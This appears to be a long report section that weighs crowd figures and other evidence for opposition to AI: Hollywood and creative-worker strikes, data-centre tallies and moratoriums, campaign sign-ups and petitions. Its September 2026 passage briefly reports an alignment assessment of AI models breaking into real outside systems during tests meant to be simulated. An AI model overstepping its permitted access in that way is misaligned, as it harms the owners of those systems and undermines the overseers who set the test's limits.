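Performers also object to having their voices and faces copied. In 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice for a chatbot, and the company changed the voice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Mexican voice actors demand regulation on AI voice cloning*. In January 2026 eight French voice actors sent formal notices to two American companies that had cloned their voices without consent, Dawn (2026) reported. British actors raised the same issue in an open letter that November.

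### ArtStation, December 2022

The first mass protest by artists against generative AI took place on ArtStation, a website where professional artists show their portfolios. After AI-generated pictures began to appear on its homepage in early December 2022, users repeatedly posted the same image, a crossed-out "AI" with a message rejecting AI-generated pictures. PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* (2022) credits the image to Alexander Nanitchkov and says it nearly took over the homepage. Epic Games, which owns ArtStation, replied that its guidelines did not prohibit artists from using AI tools.

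The number of participants is uncertain. The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022) reported hundreds of artists over two days, while 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* reported thousands. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* counted uploads instead, reporting that users had uploaded the picture thousands of times within a week. One artist could upload it several times, so thousands of uploads might have come from hundreds of people.

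### The 2023 strikes

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) was on strike from 2 May to 27 September 2023, and SAG-AFTRA from 14 July to 9 November. Both unions were striking against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the big studios and streaming services.

In *Hollywood writers strike hits 50 days without any talks with studios*, a report for the Associated Press, Fauria and Dalton (2023) described the writers' strike as mainly about streaming and its effects on their pay. The guild had also asked for limits on AI, but the studios had offered only yearly meetings about new technology. AI became more prominent once the actors joined the strike. SAG-AFTRA said the studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse the scans indefinitely, which the studios denied.

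Both unions won contract terms on AI, which bind studios but not AI developers. Under the writers' contract, a studio can't use AI to write or rewrite a script, or treat AI output as source material. The second rule protects pay, because a writer who adapts existing material can earn less than one who writes an original script. A studio also can't require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. The guild and the studios did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The actors' contract requires consent and payment for digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a real performer.

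SAG-AFTRA reported that its members approved the deal by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%. Some opponents thought the AI protections were too weak, but members voted on the whole contract, so even the "no" votes don't measure how many were worried about AI.

### Strikers, picketers and rally crowds

The highest estimate of the number of writers on strike is more than twice the lowest. KQED reported more than 11,000 in May 2023. *Los Angeles march for striking writers reveals major support* (Crosse and Wells, 2023) reported roughly 9,000 "active writers", which may leave out members who had not worked recently. The Washington Times (2023) reported that 20,000 writers had stopped working.

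Not all of SAG-AFTRA's roughly 160,000 members were on strike, although headlines often gave that as the number of strikers. The actors' union also represents broadcast journalists, announcers and DJs, many of whom work under other contracts and kept working.

Far fewer people were on the picket lines. SAG-AFTRA says the actors ran seven lines a day in Los Angeles, and its photo caption describes "thousands" at the first picket outside Universal on 4 August. Other lines were much smaller. The writers' picket at Manhattan Beach Studios usually peaked at about 30 people and occasionally reached 60, according to the WGA West's magazine, Written By.

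Picketers also came back repeatedly. One actor told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that he went to the Paramount line three times a week, having heard that the Netflix line was "too crazy". Suppose, using invented numbers, that seven lines averaged 200 people each and everyone came three days out of five. About 1,400 people would have picketed on any one day and about 2,300 over the week. Adding up the daily figures for the 17 weeks of the actors' strike would give nearly 120,000, about 50 times the number of people involved.

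A big rally can draw more people than a typical picket, but not all of them are strikers. The Los Angeles County Federation of Labor held a rally in downtown Los Angeles in late May 2023. The Writers Guild of America's *L.A.'s Labor Strikes Back* (2023) describes thousands of people from unions across the city, only hundreds of them from the guild. ABC7's *Multi-union rally brings hundreds to downtown LA* (2023) reported "hundreds" in the whole crowd.

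The writers' own march through Los Angeles on 21 June 2023 shows how far apart the figures for a single crowd can be:

| Source | Figure | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Fauria and Dalton | About 1,000 | News agency |
| NBC Los Angeles' *Major Hollywood unions join writers' march* (2023) | Several thousand | Local station |
| CBS News' *WGA holds big rally and march at Pan Pacific Park* | Thousands | Local station |
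| Crosse and Wells | Some 5,000 | Socialist critics of the union's leaders |
| WGA's *Solidarity by the Thousands* (2023) | More than 5,000 | Organiser |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of five, too much for two careful estimates of the same crowd. The agency's reporters may have judged it from one spot, and the guild had an obvious reason to round up. Crosse and Wells had no wish to flatter union officials, whom they accused of preparing a "betrayal", but they did want to show that ordinary members had strong support. They may also have taken their number from the guild. Two local stations reported thousands, so the crowd was probably larger than 1,000, but 5,000 is much less certain.

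The unions' own figures also conflict. SAG-AFTRA said 2,000 to 5,000 people attended a rally at Disney's Burbank studios on 22 August and called it the two unions' largest West Coast demonstration to date. Even the higher figure is below what the guild had claimed for June. The claim about the August rally could still be true if it covered only events the two unions organised jointly.

In its account of the June march, the WGA confused union membership with picket attendance. After listing speakers from several allied unions, it wrote that "the hundreds of thousands of members from these unions" had been fixtures on its picket lines. That figure is roughly the unions' total membership. If even a tenth of those members had picketed on the same day, they would have outnumbered the striking writers.

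### Why strikers are not AI protesters

A strike includes everyone who works under the contract, whatever they think of AI, so the two unions' combined membership of more than 170,000 is not a count of people who struck over AI. A screenwriter who used ChatGPT daily and cared only about streaming pay was on strike just as much as one who expected AI to take their job. Unions can also discipline members who cross a picket line, so staying off work is weaker evidence of someone's opinions than giving up a Saturday to march.

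The total would also leave out people who cared about AI but worked under a different contract. Strikers who did care about AI mostly wanted rules for how studios use it, rather than for companies to stop developing it.

Photographs aren't a reliable guide to how much a strike was about AI. KQED published one of a striker whose sign said that ChatGPT had written a bad picket sign, and another showing a sign that made fun of Quibi, a failed streaming service. Using only the first would have made an ordinary pay dispute look like a protest against AI.

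### Rallies where AI was a leading issue

The protests by creative workers that most plausibly count as large AI protests came later, after unions had made AI one of their top demands.

#### Animation workers in Burbank, August 2024

The Animation Guild held a rally in a union car park in Burbank on 10 August 2024, two days before its contract talks began. Cartoon Brew reported that the main issues were AI, layoffs and outsourcing, and quoted the guild's president as saying that animation faced "an existential threat from AI".

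The highest figure came from the guild's side, in Written By's *WGAW Members Stand Union Strong with TAG*, which reported more than 2,000 people and said guild officials considered the rally their largest. Cartoon Brew's *Huge Turnout For Animation Solidarity Rally Ahead Of AMPTP Negotiations* estimated "well over one thousand" by eye. TheWrap's *‘No Contract, No Cartoons’* (2024) reported "hundreds" of guild members, along with members of other unions.

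TheWrap also reported that the guild had more than 2,000 sign-ups the day before, the same number that later appeared as the turnout. The figures for the first San Francisco march were similarly close, with 189 sign-ups and an organiser's figure of "nearly 200". If 59% of the animation sign-ups had come, as probably happened at PauseAI's DeepMind protest, the crowd would have been about 1,200. That fits Cartoon Brew's estimate and is consistent with hundreds of guild members attending among a larger number of supporters. But union members may be more likely than PauseAI's supporters to attend after signing up, and fans could come too, so 2,000 isn't impossible.

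#### Video game performers, 2024 to 2025

SAG-AFTRA's video game strike is the clearest example of a strike mainly about AI. It began in July 2024, after more than 18 months of talks. The union wanted companies to get performers' consent and pay them fairly whenever they used AI to copy the performers' voices or movements. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *SAG-AFTRA video game actors strike over AI concerns* reported roughly 2,600 members on strike.

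More than 300 people joined the first picket, outside Warner Bros. on 1 August, according to ABC News' *Video game performers protest unregulated AI use at Warner Bros. Studios*. The Los Angeles Times' *Striking video game actors hit picket lines over AI* (2024) reported "hundreds", consistent with that figure. If all of them were striking video game performers, about one striker in nine attended. The true share was probably lower because other union members often join pickets.

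Four weeks later, "hundreds" picketed again at Warner Bros. Games, according to Audacy's *Video game actors picket outside Warner Bros. Games for AI protections* (2024). The union suspended the strike in June 2025 after reaching the tentative deal described in Michigan Public's *Performers and video game companies reach deal that ends nearly yearlong strike* (2025). Under the deal, companies need a performer's consent to make a digital replica. Performers can withdraw consent for new material during a strike, which stops a company from recording with their replicas while they picket.

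#### Authors in London, April 2025

On 3 April 2025, authors gathered outside Meta's office in King's Cross and chanted "Meta, Meta, book thieves". Pheby (2025), in *Authors hold protest against Meta for 'stealing' work to train AI*, put the crowd at around 100. LoveReading, a book recommendation site that sympathised with the authors, reported that more than 150 members of the Society of Authors attended, including the novelists Kate Mosse and Tracy Chevalier. The figures are close enough that they could easily come from different moments of the protest.

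Even by the lower figure, this was larger than any protest for a pause in AI development held in London by then. PauseAI had drawn about 20 people to Parliament Square two months earlier.

#### Annecy and Mexico City, summer 2025

In June 2025 animators protested at the international animation festival in Annecy, France. A group of unions and other organisations wrote a statement for the occasion, reproduced in Animation Magazine (2025), that called generative AI "a copying machine that is flawed, destructive and expensive to run". There is no prominent crowd figure. The list of organisations shows that the statement had support in several countries, but not how many people attended the protest.

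A year later the protest moved inside the cinema, where spectators disrupted the premiere of *Danse Macabre*, a short film Hisko Hulsing made with the help of AI. Cartoon Brew's *Annecy Defends Hisko Hulsing After AI Protest Disrupts ‘Danse Macabre’ Premiere* reports Hulsing's account that crowds of them wore matching stickers against generative AI. The festival's artistic director condemned the disruption but acknowledged animators' wider worries about AI. Crowd estimates would be especially unreliable here because everyone in the room had come for the films and wearing a sticker takes no effort.

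In Mexico City, "dozens" of voice actors and other audiovisual workers protested at the Monument to the Revolution on 13 July 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News. They wanted the law to treat a voice as biometric data, like a fingerprint, so that nobody could use it without consent. heise online's *AI Dubbing Controversy* cites a trade association's figure of around 1,500 actors in Mexico's dubbing studios. A turnout of 60 actors would be 4% of that total.

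Mexico tightened its rules after the protest, even though the crowd was small. The law firm Garrigues has since advised companies there to add specific terms on AI use of a performer's image and voice to new contracts. The protest may have had little to do with the rule change, because voice actors were also lobbying through their associations. More than 20 guilds and unions in several countries had joined the campaign, according to eNCA's *'Don't steal our voices'*.

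#### The missing figures for 2026

It is unclear which creative workers' protest of 2026 was the largest, because the most likely candidates have no prominent crowd figure. AFM (2026) invited its members, four other unions and the public to Times Square on 11 March, during its talks with the record labels. Elsila's report for the New York musicians' union names 13 leaders, musicians and allies who were there, but does not give the size of the crowd. A union magazine has good reason to print a large number, so the omission weakly suggests that the crowd was modest.

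On 19 May musicians protested in New York, Los Angeles and Austin against deals between labels and AI companies. The New York protesters marched from Columbus Circle to Universal Music's offices, then rallied outside Warner Music, according to The Playground's *Musicians launch ‘NO AI SELLOUT’ protests against AI licensing deals* (2026). French voice actors protested in the streets of Paris under the slogan "Touche pas à ma VF" (hands off my French dub). Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026) describes a campaign by Australian artists and journalists. None of these has a well-known head count.

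Hollywood's two big unions might have supplied much larger crowds, but neither went on strike in 2026. WGA members approved a new contract in April by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA (2026). It focused on the writers' health plan and added only a few AI protections, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026). SAG-AFTRA's new contract went further on AI. Before using a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated actor not based on a real one, a producer must show that it would bring "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract doesn't define that phrase.

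### How the sizes compare with the pause marches

| Date | Protest | Organiser or sympathetic source | Press | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2023 | Writers' march, Los Angeles | More than 5,000 | From about 1,000 to "several thousand" | One issue of several |
| 22 August 2023 | Actors' and writers' rally, Burbank | 2,000 to 5,000 | No prominent figure | One issue of several |
| 1 August 2024 | Video game picket, Burbank | No prominent figure | More than 300 | Main issue |
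| 10 August 2024 | Animation rally, Burbank | More than 2,000 | "Hundreds" of guild members; "well over one thousand" in all | A leading issue |
| 3 April 2025 | Authors at Meta, London | More than 150 | Around 100 | Main issue |
| June 2025 | Animators, Annecy | No prominent figure | No prominent figure | Main issue |
| 13 July 2025 | Voice actors, Mexico City | No prominent figure | "Dozens" | Main issue |
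| 11 March 2026 | Musicians, Times Square | No prominent figure | No prominent figure | A leading issue, with pay |

The 2023 rallies were several times as large as the London march of February 2026, which probably peaked at 200 to 300 people. Protests mainly about AI were much closer in size to that march. The first video game picket was about as large, and the authors' protest was smaller. The exception was the animation rally, which probably drew over 1,000 people, some of whom came about layoffs and outsourcing. That is as many as the highest estimate for PauseAI's march in November 2026.

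Comparing weekday protests makes the unions look stronger, because striking performers have stopped work while most people who want a pause in AI development have jobs to go to. The video game pickets drew hundreds of people on a Thursday and a Wednesday, while weekday protests outside AI companies in San Francisco drew between one and three dozen.

### Why unions can bring out more people

A union already has a list of members, and often has paid staff and years of practice at contacting them, so even a low response produces a respectable crowd. The Society of Authors has more than 12,000 members, so a protest of 150 needed only about one in 80 of them. PauseAI UK had perhaps 100 reliable volunteers in the summer of 2026.

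Union members also attend other unions' protests. Animation workers had joined the writers' pickets in 2023, and Written By says that more than 50 writers came to the animation rally in return. The Hollywood unions had jointly encouraged all their members to attend. Pause groups can count on less of this support because they have rarely had crowds to send to other groups' protests. Many of the Hollywood workers also live around Los Angeles, within driving distance of the same few studios, which makes turnout easier.

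Union members have a direct stake in the result. A performer who pickets for a consent rule may use it at the next job, and the employer being picketed can grant it. An international treaty would benefit everyone, including those who didn't march for it, which economists call a free-rider problem. Unions have this problem too, but less, since colleagues notice who turned up.

A negotiating date gives people a reason to come this week rather than next month. The animation rally fell on the Saturday before the talks, with the guild's contract due to expire the following Friday. No such deadline applies to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so pause groups have to schedule their protests around a summit or a conference. But turnout can also fall once a contract date has passed. The writers' new agreement runs until 1 May 2030, and the guild will have much less reason to hold large protests before then.

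A membership list is probably not enough to draw a large crowd without a contract dispute. The authors in London and the voice actors in Mexico City were not on strike, and their protests drew from dozens to about 150 people, similar to the turnout for the pause groups.

### Common ground with the pause campaign

Artists and pause groups have cooperated mostly by signing the same documents. SAG-AFTRA and PauseAI both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and leaders of national unions helped to found Irreplaceable. Pull the Plug complains about the taking of copyrighted work, among other things, so artists had a reason to join the London march of February 2026, but none of the five groups that called it was a creative union. There is no prominent example of a creative union and PauseAI organising a rally together.

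Their aims are in some tension. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). Bargaining produces rules for using AI, so unions that rely on it assume that employers will use AI. The musicians who chanted "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" in Times Square also accepted that AI would go on learning. If they received a share of licensing fees, they would gain from the growth of the companies that paid them.

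PauseAI has little reason to care who gets licensing fees. If superintelligent AI is as dangerous as the group believes, training it only on licensed books would not make it safer.

Some artists do not want a licensing deal, and the unions at Annecy rejected generative AI altogether. A strict consent rule could also slow the training of frontier models by depriving developers of much of the text they use. The size of the delay would depend on how many authors refused and whether developers could do without their books.

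Some artists have found closer allies among people who oppose data centres. In 2026 artists protested at Shutters on the Beach, a hotel in Santa Monica, as the AI music company Suno celebrated a valuation of $5.4 billion there. The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, compared the protesters with residents whose homes are in the path of new power lines for AI in *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation*. It argued that in both cases a few companies collect the gains while other people bear the costs.

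## Project tallies and meeting attendance: opposition to data centres

Opponents of data centres have formed hundreds of local groups, but hardly anyone has counted attendance at their protests. Researchers count disrupted projects, groups and local laws instead. People also disagree about whether these are protests against AI, since many of the residents' objections would apply to any building that used as much electricity and water.

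### What residents object to

The best-known American tally comes from Data Center Watch, a research project. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists the usual complaints as higher utility bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space, but not AI models.

Some of the opposition is older than the AI boom. Neighbours in Fairfax County, Virginia, got a planned data centre deferred indefinitely on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Local governments also tend to treat data centres like other unpopular infrastructure. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) describes county boards in Iowa, Indiana and Colorado that used a single measure to pause some mixture of data centres, solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. These boards were presumably worried about land and power lines rather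 than what language models might do.

National groups have since connected these local disputes to AI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls for a national halt to construction in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. Food & Water Watch was one of Irreplaceable's partners for its October walkout. A photo caption in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, 2026) describes what was evidently the London march of February 2026 as a demonstration "against unregulated Artificial Intelligence and data centers", though about half the marchers had probably come with PauseAI.

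Fortune (2026) reported research in which only 8% of Americans who opposed data centres lived near one. The other 92% may dislike AI, but they may also expect higher electricity bills, which don't depend on living nearby.

### How a project comes to count as blocked

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which does research for AI companies and American technology firms, according to Exponent (2025). Its analysts search local news, government filings, petitions and social media with the help of language models. They count a project as blocked if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of local opposition. They count it as delayed if something has disrupted its timetable and the developer is still seeking approval. The disruption can be a lawsuit, a residents' campaign or just a long regulatory review.

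The first report, which covers 2023 to March 2025, counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. Only six projects were blocked, and one of them, a $14 billion plan by the developer Tract in Arizona, made up nearly four-fifths of the blocked value. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby three months later, so the residents' win may have done little more than delay the industry. Data Center Watch treats the second plan as a separate project, so it still counts the first as blocked.

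The projects listed as delayed include a $3 billion one in Midlothian, Virginia, that the county had approved in October 2024. It still needed a new substation, and activists were looking for other ways to stop it.

Some of the projects that residents delayed would have been late anyway. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming opposition alone for delays "oversimplifies a complex landscape". Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 may be late, partly because of problems with power supply and permits.

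On its website, Data Center Watch calls its research "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan". It also sells that research to people who want to judge the political risk to a project. Its *Q2 2025 Update*, for example, was on sale for $2,500. A larger total makes the risk look more serious and the research more worth buying. Residents' groups have little reason to dispute a high figure that makes them look powerful. Developers could spot errors about their own projects, but the public mostly sees the summary.

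### The latest totals

TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion in April to June 2026, the most recent period with figures. This was down from 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives a total of $156 billion for all of 2025. The numbers of opposition groups come from the same tally, as reported by S&P Global, Fortune (2026) and TechSpot.

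| Period | Value blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | $64 billion | 142 |
| April to June 2025 | $98 billion | At least 188 |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | About $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | $68 billion | 843 |

The number of groups grew nearly sixfold in 15 months, partly because the search widened. The first report examined only the 28 states where the largest technology companies were planning big projects, and the latest list covers 49. The first list also included local chapters of national bodies such as the Sierra Club, and groups fighting a power plant rather than a data centre.

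The last two rows show the list gaining 437 groups in one quarter and ten in the next. This drop seems more likely to reflect a change in how Data Center Watch searches than a near halt in organising by residents, since local governments passed 173 moratoriums (temporary bans on new data centres) in June 2026 alone.

The consultancy STL Partners put the disrupted investment at roughly $77 billion in the United States and $42 billion in Europe, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). The US figure is well below what Data Center Watch counted in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so the two tallies must differ in the period they cover, their definitions or both.

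Some headlines also overstated how much had been blocked. The headline of Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) mentions only blocked projects, though the article also includes delayed ones. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* has "successfully blocked" in its headline but "blocked or delayed" in its text. In the first report, only 28% of the value was blocked, and the same share of $130 billion would be about $37 billion.

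*State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, mistakenly gives $64 billion as the estimate for August 2026. That figure is Data Center Watch's total from early 2025.

### Moratoriums

In the main academic count, at least 222 communities in 30 states had enacted moratoriums on data centres by April 2026. Bommarito, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's centre for legal informatics, compiled the count from about 4,400 local documents. The paper reporting it also offers local officials a model ordinance, but Bommarito has no obvious stake in the total.

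The count of 222 moratoriums includes some on solar, wind and battery storage, though most are on data centres. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), the project's web page, lists 24 of the 222 as pending or proposed and another 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded, which leaves 148 in force.

The number of moratoriums has since risen quickly. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) charts a later version of Bommarito's data, with 173 moratoriums in June 2026 compared with eight in June 2025. It gives a total of more than 300.

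The number of moratoriums is an unreliable measure of opposition to data centres. Officials can pass one without any protest. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported that Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centres for six months without having received a proposal, and that Independence County, Arkansas, did so until 2031. In Virginia, local governments have no legal power to pass a moratorium, so a count of moratoriums would show no opposition there, although the state had 42 of the 142 groups in Data Center Watch's first report, more than any other.

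### Rallies at state capitols and a national protest day

The biggest coordinated protest took place on 18 July 2026. That morning, Volcovici and Baertlein (2026) reported for Reuters in *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* that opponents planned to gather in at least 125 places across the United States, their first coordinated national effort. Like the 50 places given for the October walkout, this is a count of planned gatherings. There is no prominent national attendance figure.

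In September, "over 200" people rallied on the steps of the Oregon Capitol for a ban of at least three years on new data centres, according to AlterNet America (2026). Governor Tina Kotek joined them. AlterNet America, a partisan outlet that urged readers to share the news "everywhere", did not say who counted the crowd. It had an incentive to report a high number, so the crowd was probably not much larger than 200.

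Protesters filled the Missouri Capitol on 16 September to demand a statewide moratorium on data centre construction (Kellogg, 2026, *Data center protesters fill Missouri Capitol seeking a statewide construction moratorium*). The rally replaced a planned state House hearing on data centres. There is no well-known head count, but people gathered in the rotunda, so measuring its floor would at least give a maximum.

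The Dublin march of November 2026 may have been the largest, if the higher of its two reported figures, about 2,000, is right.

These crowds were similar in size to the marches on AI companies. The Oregon rally was about as large as the London march of February 2026 or the San Francisco march that July, which each probably peaked at 200 to 300 people. Only the higher figure for Dublin is well above the size of any of those marches.

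### Who goes to the hearings

Data Center Watch found that small local groups opposing data centres most often organise letter-writing campaigns and public comments at government meetings. None of the main tallies seems to record how many people attend these meetings.

Even a careful attendance record would be hard to interpret as a measure of opposition. A room's legal capacity is only the maximum allowed inside at one time, and it leaves out anyone in the corridor. A sign-in sheet may list only those who asked to speak. Both can include the developer's staff and construction workers who want the jobs. If a council chamber that holds 200 people is full, and 40 of the 60 who sign up to speak are against the project, a reporter could write that 200 residents packed the meeting or that 40 opposed the plan. The first would suggest much more opposition.

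In this report, a rally before a public hearing is a protest, but the hearing itself is not, because officials call it and people who speak there are using the procedure provided for them. This definition greatly affects the attendance total. If each of the 843 groups brought 20 people to one hearing a year, counting hearings would add nearly 17,000 attendances a year.

### How the total changes

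The table gives total attendance at protests in 2026, first without data-centre protests and then with them. The first row covers the three London marches, Stop the AI Race's three San Francisco marches and QuitGPT's rally. The low and high figures for the data-centre protests depend mostly on assumed crowd sizes, because so few of the crowds were counted.

| Protests in 2026 | Low | High | Basis |
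|---|---|---|---|
| Seven marches and rallies in London and San Francisco | 960 | 2,790 | Reported figures, with "hundreds" as 200 to 900 |
| October walkout | 250 | 3,000 | Half of 50 places with 10 people, or all with 60 |
| **Total without data centres** | **1,210** | **5,790** | |
| About 75 US demonstrations to the end of April | 750 | 4,500 | ACLED's count, with 10 or 60 people at each |
| 18 July, 125 places | 625 | 7,500 | Half the places with 10 people, or all with 60 |
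| Oregon and Dublin | 400 | 2,200 | Reported figures |
| **Total with data centres** | **About 3,000** | **About 20,000** | |

Including protests against data centres makes total attendance about two and a half to three and a half times as large. The real increase is probably greater, because the table leaves out most American data-centre protests after April. The totals count anyone who attended several protests once for each.

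The number of protests rises even more, from fewer than 60 to nearly 260 if every announced location counts as a protest. But the largest single crowd at most doubles, from 1,000 in London to 2,000 in Dublin. There are many more data-centre protests than marches on AI companies, but there is no evidence that they are usually larger.

### Whether to include them

Opposition to data centres can be included because it targets some of the same companies. Google and Meta, whose offices campaigners have marched on, are among those building data centres, which they need to train new models. A resident who stops one is obstructing the same industry, whatever the motive. The coalitions also overlap, with opponents of data centres filling a coach to London's December march and, by Scott Alexander's estimate, making up about half of one Stop the AI Race protest.

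Residents who oppose a data centre can win everything they ask for without affecting AI development. Residents near a site proposed by Tract did so when the company moved its plans elsewhere. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres, but developers can still build in the next city. A company could also satisfy many residents by paying for its own power supply and installing quieter fans, but this would not address the concerns of people who fear that AI will cause human extinction or who have lost work to image generators.

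The combined effect of this opposition on the industry has so far been small. Davis and Olson cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that American data centres may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, with construction on nearly half of it already well advanced.

Data-centre protests should count towards a measure of how much public opposition AI companies face, but not towards the number of people who have protested because they want AI itself slowed or restricted. They make up 60% to 70% of the combined attendance in the table, so a single figure for "protests against AI" would mostly count people whose views on AI nobody has asked about. It makes more sense to report separate totals for data-centre protests and protests against AI itself, and to move a rally from the first to the second only when its organisers name AI itself as a target.

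## Sign-ups, petitions and polls: support measured away from the street

Most people who worry about AI never go to a protest or a council hearing. Some join a mailing list or sign a petition, and many more express their concern only when a pollster asks. Campaigners often cite these larger numbers alongside their crowd figures, but these acts take much less effort than attending a protest.

### Members and volunteers

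In June 2026, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. Joseph Miller gave these small estimates while fundraising, when he had good reason to round up.

The chapter wants 10,000 dedicated volunteers to lobby MPs as relentlessly as the American sugar industry lobbies Congress. The plan calls for 20 volunteers living in each MP's constituency to come to the same meeting, which would take 13,000 people across Britain's 650 constituencies. Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at about 20% with the current staff and funding, and at about 50% with ten staff. But he also proposed counting anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at protests. One long march a month could meet that standard, while the current 20 volunteers meet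 theirs through work between events, so going from 20 to 10,000 would not be a like-for-like 500-fold increase.

PauseAI, the global organisation, reported over 600 members about two years after its founding, with chapters in 13 countries, an average of just under 50 members per country. Membership can mean paying a subscription or just filling in a form, so this figure is hard to compare with Miller's.

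A head count can also show that an event was smaller than its description suggests. PauseAI UK's review of its year lists a documentary screening in Parliament in October 2025, meant to inform MPs and peers about AI legislation. When a commenter asked how many had come, Miller said two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff.

### The surge of September 2026

In September 2026, AI risk made headlines through news stories about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, breaking into companies' computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic researchers, including Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, also made headlines that month with a series of warnings about extinction.

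By 12 September more than 70 British parliamentarians were urging Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street a few days later. On 18 September Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign "in recent days".

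Foot gave no source for that figure. It may well have come from Miller, who told him that "huge numbers of people" were joining for the first time, but PauseAI does not seem to have published it. It's also unclear what people had signed up to, which could have been a mailing list, membership or a statement, and whether the figure covered only Britain. Even the lowest reading, 20,000, is more than 30 times the worldwide membership PauseAI had reported about a year earlier.

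Joining a campaign is a much weaker commitment than registering for a protest. PauseAI UK's next march came two months after the surge, and the highest estimate of its size, reported by Mills and others, is 1,000. If 20,000 people in Britain had signed up in September, at most 5% of them marched in November, and fewer if some of the marchers had joined earlier. By contrast, probably more than half of the people who registered for PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind in 2025 turned up. If a campaign reports "sign-ups" without saying which kind, readers could misjudge the likely crowd by a factor of ten.

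The Downing Street protest has no known turnout figure. Foot, who interviewed Miller there, dated it to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday 16 September. They could be describing separate protests on consecutive days, but a mistaken date seems more likely. Foot's article has two photographs of protesters at the gates, which could give a minimum turnout. IBTimes UK's picture cannot, because it is credited to Unsplash, a stock photo library, although its caption mentions campaigners outside Downing Street.

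### Petitions and open letters

The largest open letters about AI have tens of thousands of signatures. By late 2025, 50,000 people had signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The open letter of March 2023 had received more than 30,000 signatures.

In October 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from an AI company over its use of copyrighted music, published a one-sentence statement against training generative AI on creative work without a licence. It launched with more than 10,000 signatures, including those of well-known actors, novelists and musicians, and later reached about 50,000. By comparison, a protest by authors at Meta's London office in April 2025 drew between 100 and 150 people.

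Other petitions are much smaller. Before the AI summit in India in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) announced that its petition had reached 1,000 signatures across several countries. About 300 people marched in London two weeks later. The petition therefore had only about three signers for every marcher, even though signing is much easier than marching, probably because most people who would have signed had never seen it.

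The September news also led individuals to start petitions. Someone named Courtney started *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* on Resistbot on 10 September, after reading the Anthropic researchers' warnings. It asks US senators to co-sponsor Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. About a week later it had 645 signers.

Checks on signatures are mostly light. People sign Courtney's petition by text message or online chat, and a text at least ties a name to a phone number. Many other sites rely on an email address, and one person can have several. Pranksters added false names to the 2023 pause letter in its first days, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping, and the organisers had to slow down and vet the list. Prominent names are easier to check than ordinary ones because their owners can complain, so the parliamentarians' appeals are the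 most reliable of these counts. If all 70 parliamentarians sat at Westminster, they were about 5% of the two houses combined.

A campaign's reach could also be mistaken for support. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* statement calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Its form asks for a name, email address, country and postcode, so that the organisers can send American signatures to the right representative. The page describes the campaign as led by creators with "300M+ subscribers". Subscribing to their online channels does not mean endorsing a treaty, and the total may count someone who follows three of the channels three times.

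Endorsements by organisations raise a similar problem. The American Federation of Teachers, a union with around 1.8 million members, has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Counting every member of every endorsing body as a supporter would give a total in the millions, but most of those people have probably never heard of the declaration.

### What the pollsters asked

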